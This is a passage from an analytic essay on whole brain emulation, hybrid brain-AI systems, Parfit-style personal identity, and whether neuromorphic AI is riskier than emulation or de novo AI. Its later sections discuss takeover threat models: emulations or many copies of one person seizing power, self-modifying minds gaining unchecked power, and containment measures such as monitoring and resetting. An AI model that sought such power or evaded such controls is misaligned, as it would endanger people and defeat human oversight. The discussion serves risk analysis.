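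The reverse can also happen. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread, points out that engineers could change what an emulation finds pleasant or painful by changing the density of receptors on its simulated cells. The emulation would still remember loving its children but no longer care about them. Judged by its memories, it would still be close to the original person, but its drives might no longer be human.

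A blend shouldn't have to meet every criterion perfectly, because living people don't. A patient with severe amnesia, for example, can't form new memories but is obviously human. The criteria are more useful for describing what a blend has lost than for passing or failing it.

### Whether a filled-in memory counts

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the view that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and other mental connections. Versions of the view differ over what may cause the continuity. The strictest requires the normal cause, the continued existence of the person's brain. Another allows any reliable cause, and the most permissive allows any cause.

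Suppose the scan of a woman named Maria missed the tissue that held her memory of a childhood dog. A network could fill the gap by inferring the memory from traces in neighbouring tissue or from her diary and photographs. It could also generate a typical memory of a childhood dog that happens to match hers.

If only the normal cause counts, none of these is Maria's memory, but neither is any other memory in the emulation, however accurately the builders copied it. This version rules out uploading altogether, so it can't distinguish an accurately copied memory from one made to fill a gap.

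If any reliable cause counts, what matters is how the method performs in general. The key question is whether the network would have supplied a different memory if Maria's dog had been different. Let *M* be the real memory, varying from person to person, and *M̂* the one the network supplies. The information that the filled-in memory carries about the real one is

*I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)*

where *H(M)* is the uncertainty about the real memory and *H(M | M̂)* is the uncertainty that remains once the filled-in memory is known. A method that gives everyone the same typical dog scores zero, even for the people whose dog matches. Inference from neighbouring tissue might score well. Builders could check this by hiding intact tissue from the network and seeing how accurately it restored what they had hidden. The diary scores well for the facts Maria wrote down, such as the dog's name, and badly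 for how the dog smelled. Part of a vivid filled-in scene could therefore count as her memory while the rest was invention.

The most permissive version is harder to apply. Parfit concludes that what fundamentally matters is psychological connectedness and continuity "with any cause". The network caused the lucky guess, but Maria's experience played no part in it. The guess still fails if continuity requires some causal route, however strange, from her experience to the later memory. If a match is enough, the guess passes, but so would a stranger who imagined the same dog. It is hard to accept that two people could become psychologically continuous by coincidence.

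A few invented details wouldn't stop the emulation from being Maria, because ordinary memory is also partly reconstruction, and people often confidently misremember events. The choice between these versions matters much more if a network supplied half of her memories.

Reconstruction from records creates this situation. Chalmers's essay, excerpted from his 2010 paper, lists it as a possible form of uploading. He regards reconstruction from brain scans as very similar to ordinary uploading, differing mainly in the delay. That seems right if the scans contain nearly everything, because stored data don't become less accurate over time. If only letters and videos were available, most of the mind would come from gap-filling, and much of its past would be made up, as with the language model trained on a diary.

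### Three systems against the four criteria

The criteria conflict most clearly when applied to three hypothetical systems. The first is an emulation of one person in which a module trained on recordings from her and other people replaces the hippocampus. The second is a model of a generic human brain, built from data averaged across many donors. The third is an AI with a standard engineering design, trained only on one person's neural recordings and behaviour.

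| Criterion | Emulation with learned memory module | Averaged human brain | AI trained on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal descent from one person | Yes, except for what the module learned from others | No, since no single donor is the source | Yes, for everything it learned |
| Same mechanism | Yes, outside the module | Yes, if averaging left working circuits | No |
| Resemblance to a particular person | Close at first | None | Possibly close in situations the recordings cover |
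| Human innate drives | Yes, if the builders copied the regions behind them | Yes, on the same condition | Imitated at most |

The emulation does best. Its main weakness is that every new memory has to pass through the module, so small errors in what it learns could slowly change its character. Its memories of the recent past are also at risk. Many researchers think memories depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually rely more on the cortex, so the emulation might remember its childhood better than its last month.

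The averaged brain is a human mind, but not the mind of anyone who has lived. Averaging would probably erase the donors' memories, because people store different experiences in different connections. The brain would then have to learn about the world as a child does. It has no substantial psychological continuity with any donor, so it isn't a continuation of one under any of Parfit's versions of the psychological criterion.

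The criteria conflict most over the AI trained on one person. Its training is a reliable cause of whatever it reproduces of her. If it has mental states at all, it could therefore count as her continuation under the version of Parfit's view that accepts any reliable cause, even though it contains none of her circuits. Judged by its mechanism and drives, it isn't even human. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Catherine Liang uses the term "digital descendant" for a model that imitates a person's memories, personality and behaviour. The term suits this AI because it indicates where the AI came from without implying that the person survived.

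### Counting the survivors

Suppose an archive runs 3,000 systems and reports that 3,000 humans have survived in it. A thousand are emulations with learned memory modules, each of a different person. Another thousand are averaged brains that started from one model and then led separate lives. The last thousand are AIs, each trained on a different person who is not among those emulated.

The emulations and the AIs meet the criterion of causal descent, for a count of 2,000. Resemblance includes at most those same 2,000. The emulations and the averaged brains meet the criteria of human drives and mechanism, which also gives 2,000. Two auditors using different criteria could therefore both count 2,000 but disagree about half of the systems they included. Only the thousand emulations meet all four criteria.

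The word "surviving" narrows the count further, because only someone who existed before can survive. The averaged brains therefore can't be survivors on any criterion, and are better described as new human minds. An archive of only averaged brains might preserve humanity as a kind of mind even though every actual human being was dead.

Duplicates cause another problem. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Ten running copies of Maria would then all be the same person. On Parfit's account, by contrast, a later person is Maria only if nobody else is also psychologically continuous with her. If a second, equally good copy were started, neither copy would be Maria, even though nobody had been harmed. Parfit can accept this because he thinks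 that identity isn't what matters, and that the relation that does matter holds between Maria and both copies.

To report honestly, the archive would separately count the original people it had preserved, the human minds it was running and the systems that only imitated someone. It would also say how much of each system came from gap-filling. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, worries that people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really "them". Someone choosing destructive uploading would need to know which of the three groups she would be in.

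### Whether a continuum makes the line meaningless

All these categories have blurred edges, so some people conclude that the distinction is empty. The thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that engineers could keep altering an emulation until it became neuromorphic, and concludes that one technology "flows into" the other, with no fundamental separation between them.

A stricter version of the argument uses *H(n)*, the claim that a system is still a human mind after engineers have replaced *n* of its thousand parts with unrelated machinery. *H(0)* is true. No single replacement seems able to turn a human mind into something else, so if *H(n)* is true, *H(n+1)* should be too. Together, these premises imply that the system is still a human mind after a thousand replacements, even though it contains nothing human.

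The usual reply is that a vague border can still have clear cases on both sides. A child doesn't become an adult on any particular day, yet a five-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is not. Lawmakers pick a birthday because they need a definite cutoff, and they often pick different birthdays for different purposes. Likewise, an accurate emulation of Maria and a chess program are different kinds of thing, even if someone could turn one into the other through a long enough series of changes, with no obvious place to draw the line.

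Parfit treats identity similarly. In his example, a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If nothing in the rules settles whether it is the same club, the question may have no answer, even though everyone knows everything that happened. He calls such questions "empty". People can still choose an answer, but they would be choosing a description, not discovering a further fact. Someone who thinks that a person is an entity separate from the brain and its experiences will disagree, and may insist on a sharp line even if nobody can find it.

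The reply works for the two ends of the series but gives little help in the middle, where many real systems may fall. The thousand steps also don't have to be equally important. Replacing one small part of the brainstem could shut down the whole system, while replacing much of the cerebellum might mostly make it clumsy. Replacing parts gradually can therefore produce sudden changes in the mind.

The AI trained on one person scores high on descent and low on mechanism, so it doesn't sit halfway along a single line from human to machine. More measurements wouldn't settle whether it is "really" human. Whoever is judging first has to decide what the answer is for, because a court dividing an inheritance has reason to care about different criteria from a laboratory predicting the system's behaviour.

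### Humanness and moral status

Deciding that a blend isn't a human mind doesn't make it acceptable to mistreat it or experiment on it. Dogs can suffer even though they aren't human, and an AI with strange drives and no human ancestor might be able to suffer too.

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that copied parts can preserve consciousness. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with components that respond exactly as the originals did, so her behaviour never changes. If she lost consciousness, it would either vanish at a single replacement, which seems arbitrary, or fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, which would leave her badly out of touch with her own experience. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would remain fully conscious throughout.

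His conclusion depends on each new part being a functional duplicate of the old one. A learned module generally isn't, so the argument no longer applies: the person's behaviour might change, and she might notice and complain. A blend might still be conscious, but this argument can't establish that it would be. It also remains unresolved whether any computer could be conscious. Biological theories deny it, while functionalist theories allow it if the computer has the right organisation.

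A conscious blend with human drives would have a strong claim to decent treatment, but it wouldn't automatically be entitled to the original person's property and relationships. Chalmers imagines that Dave's brain survives being uploaded, leaving both a biological and a digital Dave. He writes that the digital Dave presumably has some rights, but that it is natural to think the house and friends still belong to the biological Dave.

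## Judging whether neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than emulation

Writers on AI risk often rank neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of three routes to human-level machine intelligence, the other two being whole brain emulation and de novo AI. Nick Bostrom argued for this ranking in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted it and went on to compare all three routes. Their reasoning comes down to six steps:

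1. An accurate emulation has the motives of the person it copies.
2. Those motives include safeguards, such as compassion, that make a powerful agent less dangerous.
3. Engineers can design a de novo system cleanly enough to choose its goals and, ideally, to prove that it will keep them.
4. The builders of neuromorphic AI can copy what makes a brain intelligent without copying human motives.
5. They can do so without fully understanding the result, so they can't choose its goals as reliably as the engineers of a clean design.
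6. Neuromorphic AI may therefore have neither human motives nor well-chosen goals, which makes it the least safe of the three.

The conclusion that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous option combines two comparisons, and either could be wrong without the other. Emulation is supposed to be safer than neuromorphic AI because it inherits human motives, while de novo AI is supposed to be safer than neuromorphic AI because its design is clean.

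Eth draws the ranking as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. He gives no equation, but a simple one with the right shape is

*S(x) = −x + 2x⁴*

where *x* runs from 0 (nothing in common with a brain) to 1 (an exact copy). The term *−x* stands for growing messiness, which makes a system harder to align with any chosen goal. The term *2x⁴* stands for human values, which contribute little until the copy is nearly complete. Safety starts at 0, falls to about −0.38 halfway along, recovers to 0 at *x* ≈ 0.79 and ends at 1.

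The curve dips only because human values appear late, when a system is already very similar to a brain. With *2√x* in place of *2x⁴*, the curve would rise throughout, and every increase in similarity would make AI safer. Eth has no data to decide between such curves. Similarity also isn't a single quantity, since two systems could each copy half of a brain and share no parts. Whether values appear early or late depends on which parts the builders copy first.

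### Whether an emulation would have good values

Bostrom had doubts about inherited values himself. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of his chapter 14, he observed that humans are often not very nice and that human nature may be a poor template. Mineault and colleagues add that an emulation could inherit aggression and power-seeking along with everything else. (One member of the reading group suggested copying elephants, which don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.)

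The ranking can still hold despite this objection because, as Mineault and colleagues point out, an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives, not safe in absolute terms. Most people, however selfish, would not want everyone else dead, while an AI with arbitrary goals might not care. But an emulated sadist could hurt people on purpose, whereas an indifferent AI might hurt them only as a side effect of something else, so the ranking depends heavily on who is copied.

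Eth expects the first projects to choose unusually ethical people to emulate, because the stakes would be high and the public would argue over the choice. He concedes that this preference might not last. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a later world in which firms copy whichever workers are most profitable. Eth thinks this market pressure would presumably outweigh any such preference.

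Bostrom's other doubt, that inheriting someone's values might take a more accurate copy than doing her job, is harder to answer. Suppose a firm emulates an accountant. If the emulation can't add, the firm will notice within a day and keep improving the model until it can. But the firm might never notice that the emulation no longer minds when a client loses his savings, because the daily work doesn't depend on whether it minds. Customers pay for competence, so a firm could easily stop improving the copy before it was accurate enough to preserve the accountant's values.

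There is also a biological reason to expect competence to survive errors that change character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from the AI system Claude, notes that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. By contrast, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. According to the memo, this suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses would probably remain coherent, but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality.

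Eth is more hopeful, inferring from the brain's resilience that an emulation could tolerate minor mistakes. Both views may be right about different kinds of mistakes. A scanning error that loses a small patch of tissue is like a minor injury, which the rest of the brain can often work around. A wrong constant in the learning rule affects every synapse that uses the rule, leaving no healthy region to compensate.

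### Learning without the drives

Builders can copy intelligence without copying human motives only if the two depend on at least partly different brain mechanisms. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a boundary between them in a series of posts that Mineault and colleagues summarise. His "learning subsystem" includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch during an animal's life, and he estimates that it makes up about 96 percent of the brain. His "steering subsystem" includes the brainstem and large parts of the hypothalamus. It is the source of the innate drives, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. The genome specifies most of the steering subsystem's circuits.

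In simplified form,

*G = L(E, r)*

where *L* is the learning algorithm, *E* is experience, *r* is the reward signal and *G* is the set of goals and habits that results. If *r* includes pain, hunger, affection and the approval of others, *L* may produce something like a person. If *r* is a company's profit, the same *L* could produce an equally able planner that cares about people only as far as they affect profit. A company that wants a capable machine has an obvious reason to copy *L* and hardly any reason to copy loneliness.

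Writing a substitute for *r* is hard because human rewards have many components, change over a lifetime and often shrink as a need is met. Suppose the body needs five cups of water and discomfort is *(5 − x)²*, where *x* is the number of cups it has. If the reward for drinking is the resulting fall in discomfort, the first cup is worth 25 − 16 = 9, the fifth is worth 1 and the sixth is worth −1, so the person stops after five. An engineer who instead wrote "one point per cup" would correctly represent water as rewarding, but the resulting system would never have a reason to stop drinking.

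But not all of an adult's values are in the steering subsystem. Mineault and colleagues describe how young songbirds memorise a tutor's song and then practise it. Dopamine neurons fire more when the bird's song comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. The bird learned the standard it judges its song by, but that judgement acts through an ancient reward circuit. Human tastes and loyalties may work similarly. If so, a copy of an adult's cortex would contain many learned values even without the drives.

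Those values might not last. In a standard model of learning, the value *V* that a brain attaches to something changes after each encounter by

*V ← V + α(r − V)*

where *α* is the learning rate. Suppose an emulation begins with a fondness for a friend of *V* = 1, but the circuits that make company rewarding are missing, so *r* = 0. With *α* = 0.01, *V* falls to 0.37 after 100 meetings and to 0.05 after 300. A tester who met the emulation in its first week would find it warm and loyal. Real attachments surely involve more than one number, but the example shows how a mind can keep human motives at first and lose them because nothing renews them.

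Byrnes's division is a hypothesis, and some parts have better support than others. Experiments have repeatedly found dopamine neurons that signal the difference between expected and actual reward, which fits the idea of one system training another. Atlases of brain cells also show that most of the genetic diversity of cell types lies below the cortex, as one might expect if innate drives need many specialised circuits. The claim that the cortex starts out nearly blank is less certain. If evolution built more of human nature into the cortex, a copied cortex would have some of that nature too, and neuromorphic AI would be less alien than the ranking assumes.

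### What remains of clean design

The leading de novo systems of 2026 don't fit the description in step 3. They are trained networks. Developers choose the architecture, data and feedback, but the model's habits and any goals it has are spread across a huge number of learned weights that no engineer wrote. Nobody can prove what such a model will pursue in a situation unlike its training.

Even much narrower guarantees are hard to obtain. Mineault and colleagues show how a change too small for a person to see makes an image classifier confidently label a chihuahua a microwave. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. As of 2024, the most robust networks on two standard collections of small images had taken as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, and they still did worse than people. These failures concern perception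 and play rather than motives, but developers who can't guarantee that a model will classify an image correctly are unlikely to be able to guarantee its motives.

Eth calls the task of specifying values such as fairness or happiness "Herculean", which is partly why he would rather have emulations first. His argument doesn't rely on clean design being easy, so the weakness of step 3 undermines Bostrom's preference for de novo AI over neuromorphic AI more than it undermines Eth's preference for emulation.

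De novo AI may keep one advantage, which is that a developer can test a model with fixed weights and then release exactly that model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that training and use are separate stages for an artificial network, but not for a brain. If a neuromorphic system learned continuously, as a brain does, its test results would slowly go out of date. The advantage depends on fixing the weights before release, so a de novo system that kept learning afterward would lose it.

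The memo also claims that people can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put more effort into designing and testing language models. The claim about effort is more convincing, because any brain-derived system running as software would also let its builders read every value in memory. But they would lack experience with that kind of network, and tools designed for ordinary networks might not work on it.

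Another possible advantage of language models is that they learn a detailed picture of human values from human writing. A model can represent these values without being motivated by them, but developers can at least refer to them. Neuromorphic AI could be trained on the same text, so this advantage isn't inherent to language models either.

These points no longer support a general claim that neuromorphic AI is worse than de novo AI. Comparing the two would require looking at particular designs and asking whether each one keeps learning after testing, what its reward signal is, and how well anyone understands its internals. The claim that neuromorphic AI is worse than a good emulation doesn't depend on clean design, so the rise of trained networks doesn't weaken it.

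### The case that brain-likeness makes AI safer

Mineault and colleagues argue that copying from the brain could make AI safer. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they handle unfamiliar situations well, explore without constantly endangering themselves, work out what others mean and cooperate in large groups. These abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so AI might gain them by copying the right parts. Mineault and colleagues propose copying robust perception and the capacity for cooperation while avoiding features such as prejudice.

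The best evidence concerns perception. Several groups have used animals' neural activity as an extra training signal for image classifiers. In one experiment, training a classifier with recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex raised its accuracy on noisy images by 22.5 percent. In another, researchers placed a fixed model of a monkey's primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network, and its accuracy on images deliberately altered to fool it rose by 37.1 percent.

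Most of these studies compared the brain-trained network with one that had no defences. Mineault and colleagues ran a tougher comparison in simulation, using an attack-resistant artificial network in place of the brain. They trained student networks either on this network's answers alone or on both its answers and its internal activity. On the smallest dataset, students trained only on the answers got 45 percent right under attack. Matching the internal activity raised this to 62 percent, but adversarial training, the standard method of training a network on attacked images, reached 68 percent. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, which the researchers say a developer could match by roughly doubling the amount of computation.

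In a further test with colour photographs, noise in the teacher's activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit. Real neural recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues see only a narrow direct path from brain data to robustness. Robust perception also doesn't give a system good motives, and a system that is hard to fool will pursue a bad goal more reliably.

Byrnes proposes reverse-engineering the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing them and building them into AI. The result would be neuromorphic by most definitions, but step 4 would not apply, because its builders would have copied the motives on purpose. It might even be safer than an emulation of a particular person, since the builders could leave out the drives behind aggression.

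Nobody is close to doing this. Neuroscientists understand the circuits that make food rewarding fairly well, partly because those circuits are targets for obesity treatments. They know much less about social instincts, affection and parental care, which matter most for Byrnes's plan. Inferring the brain's objectives from recordings has also proved difficult. In one study, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so researchers couldn't use the recordings to distinguish between the two objectives.

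The ranking treats neuromorphic AI as capable but lacking human motives. For now, that is a reasonable description of what builders could make first, but it wouldn't be if research on social drives caught up with research on learning.

### What a faithful emulation could do

A perfectly accurate emulation of a decent person would still be dangerous in ways the person was not, because software can run faster, be in many places at once and change itself. Hanson, quoted by Eth, estimates that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, and sometimes a million times faster.

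The first emulations would probably be much slower than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that the model must update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. To run at *N* times human speed, the computers have to finish each update in *100/N* microseconds. The calculation alone would take about 11 microseconds on about 20,000 H100-class chips, which is the memo's estimate of the number needed just to hold the brain's data. That fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed, with some time left for the chips to communicate, but not within the 10 microseconds available at ten times. These are rough estimates for present hardware, and a simplified model could run faster.

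Cost would also limit copying at first. The memo estimates that one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run and that 1 percent of the world's AI computing in 2027 could run about 50. If the price later fell, the incentive to make copies would grow quickly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that emulations would take vastly more computing to develop than to deploy, so their creators could profit by selling their services at scale.

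Eth finds it reassuring that seven billion people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over the world. But those people differ from one another and can resist anyone who tries. Suppose one person in 100 would seize power if given a good chance. Among 1,000 emulations of different people, about ten would try and 990 could oppose them. Among 1,000 copies of one person, the average number who would try is also ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none would and a 1 percent chance that all would.

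Self-modification adds to the danger. Eth acknowledges that every change an emulation made to itself could shift its values, although he expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into someone they didn't want to be. They may not be able to tell in advance which changes would do that. If an ordinary antidepressant can alter personality, changes that make a mind far more intelligent could alter it much more. Even if its values survived, an emulation much cleverer than everyone else would hold power that no human has ever had, and history gives little reason to trust anyone with it.

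Precautions against these dangers could wrong the emulation. Bradley and Saad hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims can easily conflict for an emulation. Locking up a suspicious program, watching everything it does and resetting it after each test is sensible if the program feels nothing, but if it is a person, these measures amount to imprisonment and perhaps something worse.

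Emulations would also probably not be the last step. Bostrom's main argument for preferring de novo AI is that it will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity must face its arrival sooner or later. Building emulations first would add one dangerous transition to another. Let *e* be the risk of catastrophe from emulations, *d* the risk from de novo AI if it comes first, and *d′* the risk from de novo AI if emulations already exist. Building emulations first is safer only if

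*1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′) < d*

If *e* is 5 percent and *d* is 20 percent, emulations would have to reduce the later risk below about 15.8 percent to be justified. These figures are only illustrative, but the condition implies that safe emulations aren't enough if they do nothing to make later AI safer.

Eth thinks fast, able and well-chosen emulations would help a great deal, because they could work on the safety of de novo AI and give it more feedback about human values than biological people could. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 27*, minds closer to the new AI in speed and ability might also find it easier to control. But Hanson's world of emulations is fiercely competitive, and Eth admits that firms in it might treat safeguards as luxuries. According to the same notes, Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but has an unclear effect on total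 risk.

### How gap-filling weakens the case for trust

So far the comparison has assumed that an emulation is complete. Real emulations would probably mix parts copied from a brain with parts filled in by machine learning, and according to a 2026 argument, every learned part weakens the case for trusting the result. People would trust an emulation because its parts came from a human being, so a learned part needs some other justification. Builders would usually train that part until the whole system worked, but many different parts could make the system work without making it human.

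It is easier to test whether a mind works than whether it works in a human way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 possible learning rules would make an emulation competent, but only five are close enough to the brain's to preserve human character. If training for competence alone is equally likely to find any of the 100, it has a 5 percent chance of finding a suitable one. Now add a personality test that all five suitable rules pass, along with 19 of the other 95. An emulation that passes still has only about a 21 percent chance of having a suitable rule.

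Builders could train the missing part to imitate the person, not just to be useful, which would help in situations like those in the training data. But no recording of the original could show how the emulation would behave with far more power than the original ever had, and that behaviour matters most for safety.

Eth's suggestion that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations has a similar problem. Their methods rely on patterns found in humans. For example, people who show remorse tend to behave differently afterwards from people who don't. In a blend with substitute drives, the same words and expressions might predict something else or nothing at all. Screening is therefore most reliable for accurate emulations, even though other systems need it more.

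The argument still goes too far if it treats all gaps alike. A learned substitute for early vision could make an emulation see slightly oddly and leave its character intact. What matters is how directly the part shapes motives and how soon an error would become visible:

| Part filled in by machine learning | Likely effect of an error on motives | When the error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early vision, hearing and control of movement | Small | Quickly, in ordinary tasks |
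| Storage of new memories | Gradual, because remembered experiences shape later preferences | Over weeks or months |
| Cortical circuits that hold learned values | Loss of the person's own loyalties and scruples | Only in situations that call on them |
| Learning rule | Slow change in personality throughout the brain | After the early tests are over |
| Innate drives and the neuromodulators that carry their signals | Loss of what creates and renews human motives | Possibly late, because learned habits hide it |

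Gaps in the drives and the learning rule are therefore the most serious, because they affect what every other part of the brain learns. A blend with such gaps could pass months of tests before anyone noticed them, and a connectome does little to fill them. But the circuits behind the drives lie mostly within the roughly 1 percent of neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, so researchers who cared about safety could feasibly measure those circuits far more thoroughly than the rest of the brain.

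The blend that best preserves a person may not be the safest. A model averaged from many donors continues nobody's life, but if its drives and learning rule are accurate, it has the human safeguards that the ranking relies on. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. No known person's record could serve as evidence of its character, but it could still be safer than a copy of a kind and famous woman if the copy had her exact memories but got its drives from a training run.

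## Judging whether an emulation project will produce neuromorphic AI first

A brain emulation project may run out of money, or stall because nobody can measure something it needs. It will still leave behind models of particular circuits, software for fitting them to data, and staff who know how to use both. If other people can use these to build neuromorphic AI, a project meant to produce a human mind will have hastened the arrival of a machine that has a brain's abilities but lacks a person's motives.

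In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of link "technology coupling", meaning that work on one technology reliably tends to produce another, either because the second is a step toward the first or because it is an obvious further use of the same knowledge. In The Conversation, he said he expected emulation work to "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude and distorted "human-ish mind". A perfected emulation, which might keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, would come later still.

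### How the worry arose

People concerned about AI risk at first liked emulation. In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority of participants expected emulation to make the arrival of general AI safer. Salamon's abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports the poll and gives some reasons for the optimism. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so they could help choose whom to emulate. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor less humanlike AI systems built later.

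Both reasons apply once emulations exist, and don't cover what might happen while they are being developed. That question came up at a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote a report on the workshop for the Singularity Institute, a research group working on AI risk. One reader of the report, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI, was still fairly hopeful and guessed that emulation would offer more research that contributed little to neuromorphic AI.

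### The case that emulation research is harmful by default

In 2026 a critic of emulation research argued the opposite. The critic thinks a true human emulation would be extremely valuable, and objects only to the attempt to build one. The critic argues that partial emulations will come first, that some of them will have usable capabilities, and that AI developers will take those capabilities. The critic claims no expertise in neuroscience and says these opinions are recent.

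"Partial emulation" here means anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

The first step depends on progress being uneven. Parts of the brain differ in size, rarity, speed of change and how easily instruments can reach them, so researchers will master some long before others. Brain research has produced data gradually, unlike an imaginable scanner that delivers nothing for 95 percent of a project and then delivers everything. The critic compares the task to modelling a living cell in every detail, not to copying a program off a hard drive that is difficult to access.

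Plans by supporters of emulation follow the same pattern. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a proposal to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The researcher known as davidad, who proposed it, argues that thought is too fast to depend on slow chemistry, so the processes that matter must happen at synapses and cell membranes. A scan would therefore have to capture how densely many kinds of protein are packed into each membrane. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that these proteins will be an obstacle and a 30 percent chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be.

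One suggestion in the dialogue is to test the method on organoids, small pieces of human neural tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan behaves the same way. Each successful test would produce a partial emulation. In the participants' discussion of what AI will speed up, tracing neurons in images comes first, then modelling their dynamics, and finally making and maintaining the microscopes. So researchers could know how to turn a scan into a working model years before they had enough microscopes to scan a person.

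The critic's second step starts by assuming that the project succeeds. Supporters want emulations because emulations could do something that existing AI can't, so at some point the project must give a computer an ability that AI developers don't yet have. Unless that ability arrives together with the whole human mind, somebody will have the ability without the mind. The critic concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be bad.

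This step is less secure than the first, because a partial emulation, such as a cortex without a brainstem, might do nothing useful. The critic replies that competence and humaneness are unlikely to depend on exactly the same parts of the brain. The effects of antidepressants give this some support, but these drugs act on complete brains, so their effects don't show how early in an emulation project competence would appear.

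The third step takes money and skill. AI companies have more computing power than any neuroscience laboratory, and they have teams dedicated to finding uses for new ideas. Gap-filling would make their work easier, because a project that gets a working system this way also shows everyone how to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable one. A company could then continue the training for profit.

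### Secrecy, and copying without understanding

The critic doubts that a project could avoid the problem by working in secret and releasing nothing until the emulation was finished. The project would be large and last many years, departing staff would take their knowledge with them, and even news that a method worked would encourage others to look for it. The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years under wartime security, and Soviet spies still obtained its bomb design.

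A second idea is to copy the brain without learning how it works. The emulation could then come first if neuromorphic AI requires a theory of how the brain produces intelligence and emulation doesn't. But if building an emulation requires all the knowledge needed to build neuromorphic AI, nobody can finish an emulation without first being able to build neuromorphic AI.

Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulation needs only low-level parts and local rules suggests that a brain could be emulated without understanding its algorithms. Byrnes considers this impractical, and has written that emulation could precede brain-inspired AI only if nobody understood those algorithms. He compares the problem to emulating *Pong*, the 1972 video game, which he says even the fastest modern computer couldn't run in real time by simulating every transistor. Programmers emulate old games by working out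 the logic of the machine, and he expects brain emulation to work the same way.

The comparison shows that copying some levels of detail would take too much computing power, but it doesn't show which level an emulation needs. By rough estimates, present hardware could run a model at the level of neurons and synapses as fast as a person thinks. If that level is enough, builders wouldn't have to understand the algorithm just to reach that speed, but they would still have to decide what to leave out. Linssen and Koene propose using functional tests to guide such decisions, which suggests a middle position where builders need to know what a circuit should do but not why it works.

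Even if Sandberg and Bostrom are right, the critic can reply that builders who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one, and that whoever obtains the piece doesn't need to understand it either. They could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other network.

Nobody has shown that this would work. A copy of a mouse's cortex specifies how that mouse's neurons connect, but not how to wire in a thousand times as many or what the enlarged system should be rewarded for. Training could supply both, but much of the system's ability might then come from the training. The virtual fly with a worm's connectome walked well because of the trained network attached to it. If a copied circuit learned no better than an ordinary network of equal cost, AI developers would have no reason to use it.

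A project could also leave out learning, on the theory that the dangerous algorithms lie in the slow molecular changes that alter synapses. This would probably reduce the risk, but the emulation would be like a person who can't remember a visitor ten minutes later. The critic thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

### Replies to the argument

Byrnes agrees with much of this. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess, without much confidence, that the work was harmful. But he objects to judging the whole field at once. He is enthusiastic about connectomes, especially those of the regions that hold innate drives, because he thinks they would help safety far more than they would help AI developers.

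Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of papers have already examined in small samples. A whole-brain connectome would repeat the same pattern many times and add little. It would also be a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knew but not how it worked out something new. He describes the innate drives, by contrast, as the work of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Specialists characterise about ten groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate. A connectome could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

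The critic agrees that a project that only maps connections wouldn't produce an emulation by itself, and is unsure whether it would help AI developers at all. But a human map would include the cortex, and human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that matter. The critic also distrusts this kind of argument. Researchers have often said that their work would advance safety a lot and capabilities only a little, and funders have backed projects that turned out badly because they couldn't tell which of these claims were true. Some such projects may be good, but the critic thinks funders who can't identify them should fund something else. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine each argument sceptically rather than dismiss it unexamined.

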